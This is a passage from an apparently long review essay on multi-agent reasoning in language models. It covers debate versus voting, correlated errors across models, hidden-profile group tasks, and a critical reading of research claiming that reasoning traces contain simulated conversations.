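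The method also needs uncertainty to identify the right questions to debate. Julia Hu and colleagues tested how well it does this, using Llama 3.1 8B on 300 questions that require combining several facts. They compared a vote over three samples with a debate between two agents. The table shows how often debate changed the result at each level of agreement among the three samples.

| Three samples | Questions | Debate corrects a wrong vote | Debate spoils a right vote |
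|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two agree | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All differ | 74 | 16 | 2 |

When all three samples differ, debate is fairly safe, because there is rarely a right majority to lose. But 31 of the 47 questions that debate rescued were ones on which at least two samples agreed on a wrong answer. Disagreement can't reveal those. (The paper says that 66% of the useful cases were unanimous. By its own table, that figure also includes the split votes, and the unanimous share is 36%.)

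A perfect choice between voting and debating on each question would have raised Llama's accuracy to 56.0%, compared with 43.7% for always debating. A simple rule, to debate only when all three samples differ, reached 45.0%. With Ministral 3 8B, the rule reached 50.7%, compared with 49.0% for always voting and 58.0% for a perfect choice. The rule achieved only 11% of the possible gain for Llama and 19% for Ministral, and neither improvement was statistically significant. More elaborate predictors that also used the length of the question and its context did no better.

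Asking the model directly didn't work either. For each of the 127 questions on which the samples agreed, the researchers showed Llama its answer and asked it to give a reason the answer might be wrong, then keep or change it. Llama changed all 127 answers, possibly because of the prompt's wording, so the test couldn't identify which ones needed a debate.

The record of a debate may be a better guide to the right answer than the models' first answers. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026), three different models debated questions from six tests, and the minority was right in about a quarter of the cases in which they disagreed. A small classifier trained on features of the debate logs decided when to overrule the majority, and 81.2% of its reversals were correct. A language model acting as judge corrected more wrong answers than the classifier did, but it overturned even more right ones, so it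 lowered accuracy overall. The classifier needs a finished debate, so it can improve the final answer but can't prevent unnecessary debates.

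## Where can real differences between viewpoints come from?

Copies of one model have the same training, and in a debate they usually have the same facts, so they have little to disagree about. To get viewpoints that differ in substance, a designer could rely on chance, assign roles, combine different models or give each participant different information. Some of these methods produce much more disagreement than others, and not all of the disagreement is useful.

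### Chance

Copies of a model can behave alike even when they have a huge range of options. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with groups of agents running on the same Claude model. When one group had to build a computer game, 18 of the 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic asked the agents in another group to each make something impressive, and more than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile its own code.

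A system can also fail because its agents behave alike. In one experiment, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests, and in one run the system received 2.4 million and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more than these did, because they will have different contexts and won't all run on the same model.

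Sampling can only produce positions that the model already gives some probability. If a model would take a particular position 1% of the time, forty samples have about a one in three chance of including it.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured repetition on a larger scale. They collected real requests that have many acceptable answers and drew 50 responses to each from every model. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the embeddings were. Unrelated responses score between 0.1 and 0.2, and identical ones score 1. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

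Two responses can score 0.8 and still express different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined pairs of responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

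It's also unclear whether people would be more varied. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample, 80.5% of the metaphors for time involved a river, but this is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. They tried to collect human answers for comparison but didn't use the responses because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Roles

Telling a model to be someone else changes its wording more reliably than its ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues had fifteen models write metaphors on twelve topics, first with a plain request and then in the role of a poet known for startling imagery. The poet's responses were much more varied by one measure of their embeddings, which estimates how many independent directions they vary in and rose from 44 to 120. But when a language model sorted the responses by their central idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0,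 which could be chance. The most common idea did become less dominant. (The sorting model also couldn't classify many of the poet's responses, which makes both results less certain.)

In debates that Ferreira and colleagues ran, giving the agents personas lowered accuracy and did not make their first answers disagree more often. In its game-building experiment, Anthropic tried assigning agents jobs such as programming, art direction and play testing, and also tried making one agent the chief executive. Neither change made much difference, and all the games were bad.

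Telling agents where to look may make their viewpoints differ more than telling them whom to imitate. Anthropic had agents search open-source software for security flaws in two ways. Agents that worked separately, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 flaws. A group of 45 agents that could talk to one another and look anywhere found 266, using about four times as many tokens. The two sets of results had only 12 flaws in common, so the group missed nine that the separate agents found. The experiment shows that copies of one model can find different things if they search differently, but it didn't compare this with giving them personas.

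### Different models, similar mistakes

Models from different companies may make many of the same mistakes, even though their training differs. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the recorded answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so choosing among them at random would have produced a match a third of the time. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

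More accurate models shared more of their mistakes. On the first leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers 13.5 percentage points more often. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. On the second leaderboard, a shared company or architecture mattered somewhat more than accuracy.

Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, and a fair measure of similarity has to correct for this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from an existing formula:

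similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 90% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, for an expected agreement of 82%. If they agree on 91%, they exceed expected agreement by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this formula to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability each model gives to every option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with those from other developers in its group, and found that mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups.

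*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found the same pattern when models judged which of two answers was better. Frontier models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as different Gemini models had with one another. By the formula for averages, any number of predictors with that correlation are worth at most 2.4 independent ones. The correlation between a frontier model and an open model was only 0.07, but the open models were less accurate on this test.

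Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that fifteen frontier models were all wrong on 3.3% of questions, about thirty times the rate that a standard statistical model predicts from their pairwise correlations. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models answering a test question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On the same test, a vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

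Some of these results may exaggerate how alike the models are. Certain wrong options would tempt anybody, so even very different models can share more wrong answers than random guessing would produce. When the answer key is wrong, good models will all choose the right answer, and the test will count this as a shared mistake. As models improve, such questions make up a growing share of their apparent errors, which could explain part of the link between accuracy and similarity.

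Correlated forecasting errors are similarly hard to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and compares this with typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. But every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens, which may explain some of the correlation. The human figures also come from a different study, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

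Choosing models for their differences can still help if it doesn't lower their quality. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared votes among especially diverse groups of models with votes among equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten tests, mostly by small margins. The largest reduction was on Humanity's Last Exam, where, per 100 questions, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers and 1.2 fewer right answers, and left 5.5 more questions unanswered. On this test, diversity mainly replaced wrong answers with no answer, which may be an improvement if a person can then look at the question.

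On open-ended requests, Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' answers. Some models used the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. The earlier objection that different ideas can score 0.7 applies here too. However, models differ in which requests they answer with the most variety. On one set of requests in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), picking the most varied model for each request covered 59.6% of the range of answers, compared with 47.0% for the best single model, but this assumes knowing in advance which model to pick.

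### Should a system mix models or resample the best one?

Junlin Wang, Jue Wang and colleagues (2024) argued for combining different models in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*. Several models, called proposers, each answer a question, and another model, the aggregator, reads the answers and writes a new one. The system can repeat this in layers. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a version of GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer. With two layers, the system won 61.3% of comparisons using six different proposers and 56.7% using six samples from a single model.

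In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Wenzhe Li, Yong Lin and colleagues (2025) got better results from sampling one model six times than from mixing six models. Drawing all six samples from WizardLM, the strongest of the six, gave a win rate of 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for the mixture.

The two results are compatible because the outcome depends on which model supplies the samples. The 56.7% in the original paper matches the score reported elsewhere in that paper for Qwen1.5-110B as a proposer. In that same comparison, WizardLM scored 63.8%, higher than the mixture's score. So the original experiments already seem to contain evidence that resampling a good enough model beats mixing.

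Wenzhe Li and colleagues then varied the proposers and the temperature to separate the effects of quality and diversity. For each of three tests they fitted the equation

performance = α × quality + β × diversity + γ

Quality is the proposers' average accuracy, and diversity is how much their answers differ. The table shows the change in performance, in points, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each.

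| Test | Quality (α) | Diversity (β) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic questions) | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| CRUX (predicting what code does) | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 4.7 | 2.8 |

Model quality and diversity both helped, but quality helped more, and adding a different model often means adding a worse one. In another experiment, the researchers combined 30 samples from one model, then added a second model. The result rose by around 2% when the second model was about as accurate as the first, but fell by more than 1.5% when it was 5% less accurate.

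Resampling the best model requires knowing which one it is. Wenzhe Li and colleagues combined the three tests into one and used three models that each did best on a different part. Repeated samples from the best model overall scored 59.7%, the best mixture scored 60.0%, and using the best model for each part scored 62.7%. Mixing can therefore protect against choosing the wrong model when nobody knows which one suits a question, but here it gained only 0.3 percentage points over the best single model.

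More recent models are sensitive to quality in the same way. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) tested one aggregator on 200 questions that require several facts, giving it answers from either a weaker or a stronger set of three models. The table shows how often the aggregator was right.

| What the aggregator reads | Weaker models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| No suggested answers | 46.5% | 46.5% |
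| One model's answer | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| One model's answer three times | 38.8% | 58.7% |
| Three models' answers | 41.5% | 62.0% |

Reading three answers from the weaker models was worse than reading none. With the stronger models, three different answers beat one answer repeated three times by 3.3 points. Replacing the weaker models with the stronger ones improved the mixture by 20.5 points, though the stronger models were also allowed to reason at much greater length. The table's middle rows average over the three models, so they don't show whether the mixture would have beaten the best of them alone.

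A poor comparison can make diversity look more valuable than it is. On another test, Donghwan Kim found that answers from two different models beat the same answer repeated twice by 9.3 points. But they beat a single answer by only 1.0 point and did 3.0 points worse than letting the aggregator solve the problem itself, though chance could explain these last two differences.

### Different information

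Participants who know different things have a reason to talk to each other, which copies with the same facts lack. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong option and the facts favouring the right one are split among the members. Nobody tells the members that their information differs, but the group can succeed only if they share it.

Yuxuan Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents must choose where to evacuate people. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school without much privacy, and a mudslide blocks the walking trails to it. Each agent also has one fact of its own:

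- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

Neither of the first two facts rules out the bridge, but together they suggest that it will flood. The other two suggest that the tunnel is blocked. The right choice is North Hill, which people can still reach by road.

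Groups of models usually fail at this. Across 65 tasks and 15 models, they chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% in groups and 98.1% alone. On three of the tasks, discussion raised human groups' accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, still below the 60.4% that people achieved with all the facts.

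Anthropic found a similar gap in newer models. One agent with all the facts chose the right option nearly every time. Groups of four agents discussed two options and then voted, with 400 runs per model. For most models, the right option won a majority in 17% to 36% of runs. If each agent had tossed a coin, the right option would have won at least three of the four votes about 31% of the time, so many groups did no better than chance after discussion. Groups of Mythos 5 succeeded in about 85% of runs, which suggests that models can learn to close most of the gap.

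To find out why groups fail, Yuxuan Li and colleagues changed the procedure for groups of four GPT-4.1 agents on three tasks.

| Procedure | Right after discussion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion, 15 rounds | 23.3% |
| Ordinary discussion, 20 rounds | 13.3% |
| A secretary summarises each round | 10.0% |
| Agents learn that their information may differ | 36.7% |
| Agents have instructions to share everything | 46.7% |
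| One agent has instructions to dissent | 49.2% |
| Two agents have instructions to dissent | 34.2% |
| Every agent discloses all its facts first | 96.7% |

The agents could use the decisive facts once they had them, but they often agreed on an answer before those facts came up. A summary doesn't help if nobody has mentioned those facts. One dissenter roughly doubled the success rate, so assigned dissent can help when it delays agreement long enough to bring out new facts. With more dissenters, groups struggled to reach any conclusion.

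A single agent with all the facts was right 73.3% of the time on these tasks, and groups that disclosed everything first did even better. Discussion may be useful once everyone has the same information, though three tasks are too few to settle that. The researchers also chose tasks that are hard for groups, keeping generated tasks only if agents rarely solved them before talking. In ordinary work, the facts that everyone knows will often point to the right answer.

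### What one reasoner gains and loses by having all the facts

A single reasoner with all the documents in its context can't fail this way, because every voice in its trace has access to the same facts. It could still overlook the dam, but it wouldn't depend on another agent to mention it. So when the evidence fits into one context, dividing it among several agents and relying on them to recombine it is usually a bad idea.

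When all the voices share one context, a misleading document can also influence every one of them. When Becker and colleagues gave most of the agents in a group the same false passage, debate often did better than a vote, perhaps because the remaining agent could correct the others. In a single trace, every voice has seen the passage, so the reasoner has to notice the problem itself.

Some models are getting better at detecting false reports. Anthropic had an agent choose between options, such as two routes, using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent received no warning, but the reports overlapped, so it could detect lies by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

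A designer could have separate instances judge different parts of the evidence, then give their answers to one reasoner. Donghwan Kim tested a version of this on two sets of questions. On the first, the reasoner was right 47.2% of the time when it read only the answers and 65.6% when it read only the original evidence. Reading both gave 65.7%, so the separate answers added almost nothing. On the second set, the evidence alone gave 91.0%, and adding the answers lowered this to 80.7%.

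## Do reasoning models already argue with themselves?

A reasoner that has all the evidence in one context can still disagree with itself about what the evidence means. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (January 2026), Kim and colleagues argue that reasoning models already do this, and that it partly explains why they are more accurate than other models. If they are right, rewarding a model for correct answers can produce something like internal pluralism without anyone designing it. This would also be some evidence from machines for the idea that thinking involves several parties, which Minsky and later Mercier and Sperber developed in different ways.

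The paper's evidence comes from counts of conversational behaviour in reasoning traces, an experiment that alters a model's internal activations, and a training experiment with small models.

### Signs of conversation in reasoning traces

Kim and colleagues gave six models 8,262 problems covering mathematics, science, logic and following instructions. Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, were reasoning models. They mainly compared each of these with an ordinary model from the same family, DeepSeek-V3 for R1 and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct for QwQ. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the ordinary models wrote traces too.

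Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted as a judge and counted four behaviours in each trace:

- **Question and answer:** the trace poses a question and later answers it.
- **Perspective shift:** it moves to a different idea, assumption or approach.
- **Conflict of perspectives:** it disagrees with or corrects something, as in "Wait, that can't be right".
- **Reconciliation:** it combines conflicting views, as in "So perhaps both are true if...".

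On a sample of traces, the judge's counts agreed closely with those of a second model and somewhat less closely with those of a human rater.

Reasoning models write much longer traces, and a longer trace will contain more of almost anything. Kim and colleagues therefore compared models on the same problem and adjusted for length. The table shows each model's average count per trace. The "gap" is the adjusted difference, in percentage points, between the shares of traces that showed the behaviour more than once.

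| Behaviour | R1 | V3 | Gap | QwQ | Qwen-2.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 6.7 | 3.1 | +34.5 | 6.7 | 2.4 | +45.9 |
| Perspective shift | 3.5 | 1.1 | +21.3 | 5.4 | 0.8 | +37.8 |
| Conflict | 3.2 | 1.5 | +1.2 | 5.3 | 1.0 | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | 2.0 | 0.6 | +19.1 | 2.5 | 0.4 | +34.4 |

Seven of the eight gaps are large. The exception is conflict in R1, where the gap of 1.2 points could be chance. This is awkward for the paper, because conflict is what distinguishes an argument from other kinds of dialogue, and Kim and colleagues report the result only in a supplementary table. R1's traces contain about twice as many conflicts as V3's, but 3.6 times as many statements that give information, so conflict makes up a smaller share of what R1 writes. QwQ does argue more than its length would predict. (Adjusting for length can also remove too much. If a model writes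 more because it keeps raising objections, the extra length is part of the effect.)

The judge also sorted the text into twelve roles that the psychologist Robert Bales devised for observing small groups. R1's traces contained an average of 2.7 requests for information, while V3's contained almost none. Agreement and disagreement were also far more frequent in R1's traces than in V3's. But neither reasoning model's traces showed noticeable antagonism or solidarity. Tension, a category that includes expressing uncertainty, made up 60% of what Kim and colleagues call "negative emotional roles" in R1 and 76% in QwQ, so a good deal of the apparent conflict may be hedging.

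Conversational behaviour was more common on harder problems. R1's traces averaged about six conflicts on graduate-level science questions and half a conflict on simple true-or-false logic problems. These averages aren't adjusted for trace length, so some of the difference probably comes from the longer traces that hard problems require.

Kim and colleagues used a structural equation model, which is a set of linked regressions, to estimate how much the conversation contributed to accuracy. They attribute more than 20% of the reasoning models' advantage to conversational behaviours and social roles. (The exact share is uncertain because the paper gives the part of the advantage that no measured behaviour explains as 0.06 in the text and 0.253 in a table.) Each extra question and answer went with accuracy 0.9 percentage points higher, and each positive role, such as agreeing, with 2.0 points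 higher. Each extra conflict or perspective shift went with accuracy 0.6 points lower, so these data don't link more disagreement to better answers. Conflict may still do no harm, since a model that is struggling has more to object to.

### How the judge counted voices

The same judge also divided each trace into perspectives, then filled in a ten-question personality test for each perspective and described its expertise. In R1's trace for a chemistry problem, the judge found five perspectives, including one that recalled similar reactions and a "critical verifier" that questioned earlier assumptions. It found seven in a trace about rewriting the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire." V3's traces for the same two tasks had one each. Across all the problems, reasoning models averaged roughly three perspectives per trace, and the other models between one and two.

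Perspectives within a reasoning model's trace also differed more in their described expertise and in four of the five personality traits. They differed less in conscientiousness, since nearly all seemed hard-working.

Kim and colleagues tested the judge on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with two to eight participants. They removed the speakers' names and ran the text together to make it look like a reasoning trace. The judge's estimates of the number of speakers had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers. It assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. Its descriptions of expertise matched the debaters' biographies less well, with a correlation of 0.55. The paper reports no similar check of the personality scores against real people.

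This shows that the judge can separate speakers when there are several. Every debate had at least two participants, so the result doesn't show how the judge handles text by a single author. A judge that wrongly identified two speakers in every monologue could still have passed.

The judge's instructions make this problem worse. They list words such as "wait", "but" and "actually" as signs of a new perspective, along with any move from calculation to verification or error correction. Suppose a trace about the drug trial reads "Two deaths in forty is 4%. Wait, it's 5%." The judge could count two perspectives, although the model has only corrected its arithmetic. Reasoning models check their work more than other models do, so the judge will almost automatically count more perspectives in their traces.

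### What happened when researchers added surprise

Counts alone can't show that conversation improves reasoning, so Kim and colleagues intervened inside DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small model derived from R1.

At each layer, this model represents the current token as a list of 4,096 numbers, called activations. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because the model spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few patterns, called features, a little like picking out the notes in a chord. It draws them from a dictionary, which here had 32,768 features. To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at the texts in which it is active.

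Kim and colleagues had a language model read about fifty such passages for each feature and estimate how many came from conversations. They then looked for features that were mostly conversational and usually active near the start of a sentence, and picked feature 30939, which is active on words like "Oh!". A model summarised it as a marker of "surprise, realization, or acknowledgment". About 66% of its passages were conversational, and it is active on only about one token in 6,000.

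Steering consists of adding the feature's direction to the activations at every token while the model writes:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction of the feature

The test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, for example, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Without steering, the model solved 27.1% of 1,024 puzzles. Adding the feature at a strength of 10 raised the share solved to 54.8%, and subtracting the feature lowered it to 23.8%.

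Adding the feature also made the traces more conversational. Adjusted for length, they contained about 2.2 more question-and-answer exchanges, 1.2 more perspective shifts and 1.1 more conflicts. The model also checked results against the target 5.8 more times per trace (not adjusted for length).

In one published example, the model must combine 46, 54, 52 and 77 to make 75. The unsteered model writes a short paragraph, dividing by 2.5 and multiplying by 1.5, although neither number was given. The steered model begins "Okay, so I have this problem", tries many combinations separated by "Wait" and "Another idea", and finds that (46 + 54) + (52 − 77) is 75.

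The steered trace in this example is many times longer, so a simpler explanation may be that steering switched the model from a brief answer to R1's usual long search, which finds more solutions on this puzzle. Kim and colleagues adjusted for length when they compared conversational behaviours, but they did not match compute for the headline accuracies. Giving the unsteered model the same number of tokens, perhaps as several separate attempts, would have been a fairer test.

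The choice of feature matters too. Kim and colleagues selected feature 30939 by hand because earlier research linked surprise to a change of perspective. They also tried 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones, each on sixteen puzzles. The conversational features did better, but only by about 4 percentage points. Even that comparison is flawed, because only the conversational features had to be active near the start of a sentence. A feature that acts where a new step begins might redirect the reasoning even if it has nothing to do with conversation.

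Subtracting the feature lowered the score by only 3.3 points, while adding it raised the score by 27.7. If this small model depended on conversation to solve puzzles, removing the signs of it should have lowered the score more. However, the unsteered traces may have contained hardly any conversation to remove.

Kim and colleagues also report that steering made the model use a wider range of features related to personality and expertise, even after adjusting for length. This is less impressive given the lists they publish, because most of the expertise features that became more active are about mathematics, as one would expect when a model does more arithmetic. Two features appear on both lists, with identical activation figures but different descriptions. One is described as "phrases related to social interaction and community engagement" on the personality list and as "mathematical concepts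 related to integers and their properties" on the expertise list. The second description is much more plausible for a number puzzle.

### What small models learned from rewards

The training experiment asks whether conversation appears when nobody rewards it. Kim and colleagues took Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model with no instruction training, and trained it on Countdown with reinforcement learning. The reward for each attempt was

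0.9 × (1 if the answer is correct) + 0.1 × (1 if the format is correct)

Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Conflicts between perspectives became more common, as did questions followed by answers. Perspective shifts increased until about step 160, then declined as the model began to reach answers with fewer changes of approach. Reconciliation hardly rose, and Kim and colleagues suggest that the approaches were competing instead of working together.

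The task may explain much of the lack of reconciliation. An attempt at a Countdown puzzle either reaches the target or doesn't, so there is rarely anything to combine. The hospital's board can combine positions, as in "approve, with weekly liver tests", which takes something from both sides. A model that learned to argue on number puzzles might not have learned to form such compromises.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the change in the model's style with a trace from step 120, in which the model has to make 14 from 3, 56, 66 and 44. The judge found two voices in the trace, one that calculates and one that assesses progress. The model calls itself "we", writes "It seems like we need to rethink our approach", and later proposes using negative numbers.

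But the model never finds the answer, and it ends by suggesting that the puzzle may be impossible, although 44 − 3 × (66 − 56) = 14 solves it. All eight attempts use only addition and subtraction, and several are the same sum in a different order. The second voice notices the failure but doesn't identify its cause. This is only one example from a 3-billion-parameter model, but it illustrates how two voices that overlook the same thing can talk without making progress.

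This experiment is better evidence than R1 for the claim that conversation emerges from rewards alone. Kim and colleagues conclude that social reasoning emerges through reinforcement learning, not explicit supervision or fine-tuning. That conclusion is too strong for R1, because DeepSeek also trained it on examples of conversational reasoning. The small Qwen model was given no such examples in this experiment, though its original training text presumably contained plenty of human conversation.

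### Does practising dialogue help a model learn?

In a second version of the experiment, some models learned to imitate dialogues and others learned to imitate monologues before the same reinforcement learning. A larger Qwen model wrote the dialogues by inventing two to four characters with different personalities and having them solve a problem together. Kim and colleagues kept 600 dialogues that reached the correct answer and had the same model write correct monologues for the same problems. The table shows accuracy on Countdown at different points in the reinforcement learning.

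| Model | Training step | Dialogue first | Monologue first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | 18% |

With Qwen, the dialogue group started ahead, but the monologue group and the model that had seen no examples later caught up. With Llama, the gap widened during training, and the monologue group levelled off at less than half the dialogue group's accuracy. It isn't clear why the two models differ. Dialogue may matter more for a model that is slower to learn good habits, but two models are too few to tell.

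This is probably the strongest evidence in the paper, because the problems and final answers were the same in both groups. Kim and colleagues conclude that the conversational structure itself made the difference. However, the two sets of examples also differed in content. The dialogue instructions called for characters who were not too positive or polite, and included a note that disagreement can help. The monologue instructions called only for step-by-step reasoning.

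One published pair of examples gives a monologue and a dialogue solution to the same problem, finding the smallest possible sum of two numbers whose greatest common divisor is 8 and whose least common multiple is 112. Both solutions reduce it to finding two numbers that multiply to 14 and have no common factor. The monologue considers 1 and 14, then 2 and 7, and gets the right answer, 72. In the dialogue, the first character wrongly rules out 2 and 7. The second objects that they have no common factor, and the first admits the mistake.

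This dialogue includes an example of catching an error, while the monologue contains only a solution that went right the first time. A model trained to imitate the dialogue could therefore benefit from practice at correcting mistakes, regardless of the number of speakers. Researchers could test this by comparing the dialogues with monologues that contain the same mistakes and corrections. If dialogue still did better, the case that the second speaker matters would be much stronger.

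Kim and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to another task. They trained models on dialogues about Countdown, then used reinforcement learning to teach them to judge whether political claims were true, based on 23,299 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. These models improved faster at first than models without any preparation. But there was no monologue group in this test, so any kind of practice at writing out reasoning might have helped as much. (In the shorter abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Kim and colleagues mention that dialogue speeds up learning compared with base models, but leave out the comparison with monologue. This may only be to save space.)

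### A second viewpoint, or just checking?

Several of these doubts come down to whether a trace contains a second viewpoint or one viewpoint that checks its work. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive behaviors that enable self-improving reasoners*, had already identified four habits that predict how well a model improves with reinforcement learning:

- **Verification:** comparing a result with the target.
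- **Backtracking:** giving up on an approach and returning to an earlier step.
- **Subgoal setting:** dividing the problem into smaller parts.
- **Backward chaining:** starting from the goal and working back.

None of these requires two parties. Someone doing a sum alone can do all four.

Kim and colleagues treat these habits as one route by which conversation improves accuracy. In their analysis of the steering experiment, the four habits accounted for about 22% of feature 30939's effect on accuracy. The rest was "direct", which they interpret as a sign that conversational features help the model explore more possible solutions. But "direct" only means that the counts of the four habits don't explain it, so it could equally come from the extra length or from checks that the judge missed.

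A later study looked at similar behaviours without treating them as conversation. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, examined 15,282 traces from fifteen small open models, about half of them reasoning models. Some of the tests used only text and others included images. For each behaviour they calculated what they call its lift:

lift = accuracy when the behaviour is present − accuracy when it is absent

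For example, if a model is right on 60% of the traces in which it corrects itself and 50% of the others, self-correction has a lift of 10 points. The table shows the three behaviours that were much more common in reasoning models. The ranges show how results varied across tests, and the lift figures are for text-only models. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which one reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, answered each of 250 mathematics problems eight times. It compares answers to the same problem, which removes the effect of difficulty.

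| Behaviour | Reasoning models | Ordinary models | Lift | Same-question difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting itself | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Testing hypotheses | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 | +0.6 |

Considering alternatives and expressing doubt make a trace sound like several people talking, but they had little or no association with correct answers. Self-correction was associated with correct answers, particularly among traces answering the same question. Among traces with at least one error, those with self-correction reached the right answer 39 percentage points more often.

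Reasoning models recovered from errors more often than ordinary models on three of the six tests and about equally often on two. On competition mathematics problems, for example, they reached the right answer in 40.8% of the traces that contained an error, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. On the sixth test, which covers logical arguments, ordinary models recovered more often (24.5% against 11.1%) and scored higher overall (58.4% against 54.1%). Nyandwi and colleagues think this test rewards recognising the form of an argument quickly, so extra deliberation hurts performance.

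Well-calibrated confidence, meaning that the model sounds as certain as its reasoning justifies, had one of the highest lifts, at 79.6 points in text-only models. Reasoning models showed it about as often as ordinary ones. This lift should be read with caution because the model that judged the traces was given the correct answer, so it could easily label a confident trace overconfident when the answer was wrong. The lifts for self-correction and hypothesis testing are less open to this problem, since a reader can recognise those behaviours without knowing the answer.

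The study doesn't test Kim and colleagues' theory directly, because it doesn't count voices and a lift is only a correlation. A model usually corrects itself because it has made a mistake, so self-correction can have a low lift even when it helps, much as people who take medicine are on average less healthy than people who don't. But the results fit the view that the useful part of internal argument is noticing and repairing errors better than the view that voicing more alternatives is valuable in itself.

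Two further findings limit how much we can infer from R1's style. In OLMo-3, an open model, the version that learned to reason from examples corrected itself in 34.5% of traces before any reinforcement learning, compared with 1.0% for the ordinary version at the same stage. Imitation alone can therefore produce much of this behaviour. In a family of models that work with images, the lift of self-correction fell from 30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 at 32 billion. The larger models still corrected themselves often, but self-correction was much less closely related to whether they were right. We don't know whether this trend continues in the far stronger models of late 2026, but it is a reason not to assume that a result from an 8-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle applies to them.

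### One mind or several?

Readers have interpreted the paper in very different ways. The newsletter Import AI (2026) presented it, along with other research, as a sign that language models are "becoming alive", on the grounds that they have to simulate a world that includes other minds to solve hard problems.

Kim and colleagues decline to take sides on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating such a discussion. They add that the distinction may be unclear even for humans, since some theories hold that individual thought develops from imagined conversation. Their personality scores describe how passages read, and none of their experiments depends on the voices being separate minds.

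Something much simpler than a group of minds could produce this evidence. A model could have learned from human text that "wait" often comes before a correction, and from reinforcement learning that corrections lead to rewards. It would then write "wait" at useful moments without representing anyone who objects. Another model could represent distinct roles internally and switch between them. Both might produce the same trace, so we can't distinguish them by counting voices in the text. Steering could in principle distinguish them, but feature 30939 tracks a kind of word, and raising its activation doesn't show whether the model represents a particular speaker saying that word.

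## Can a model be trained to keep several viewpoints in play?

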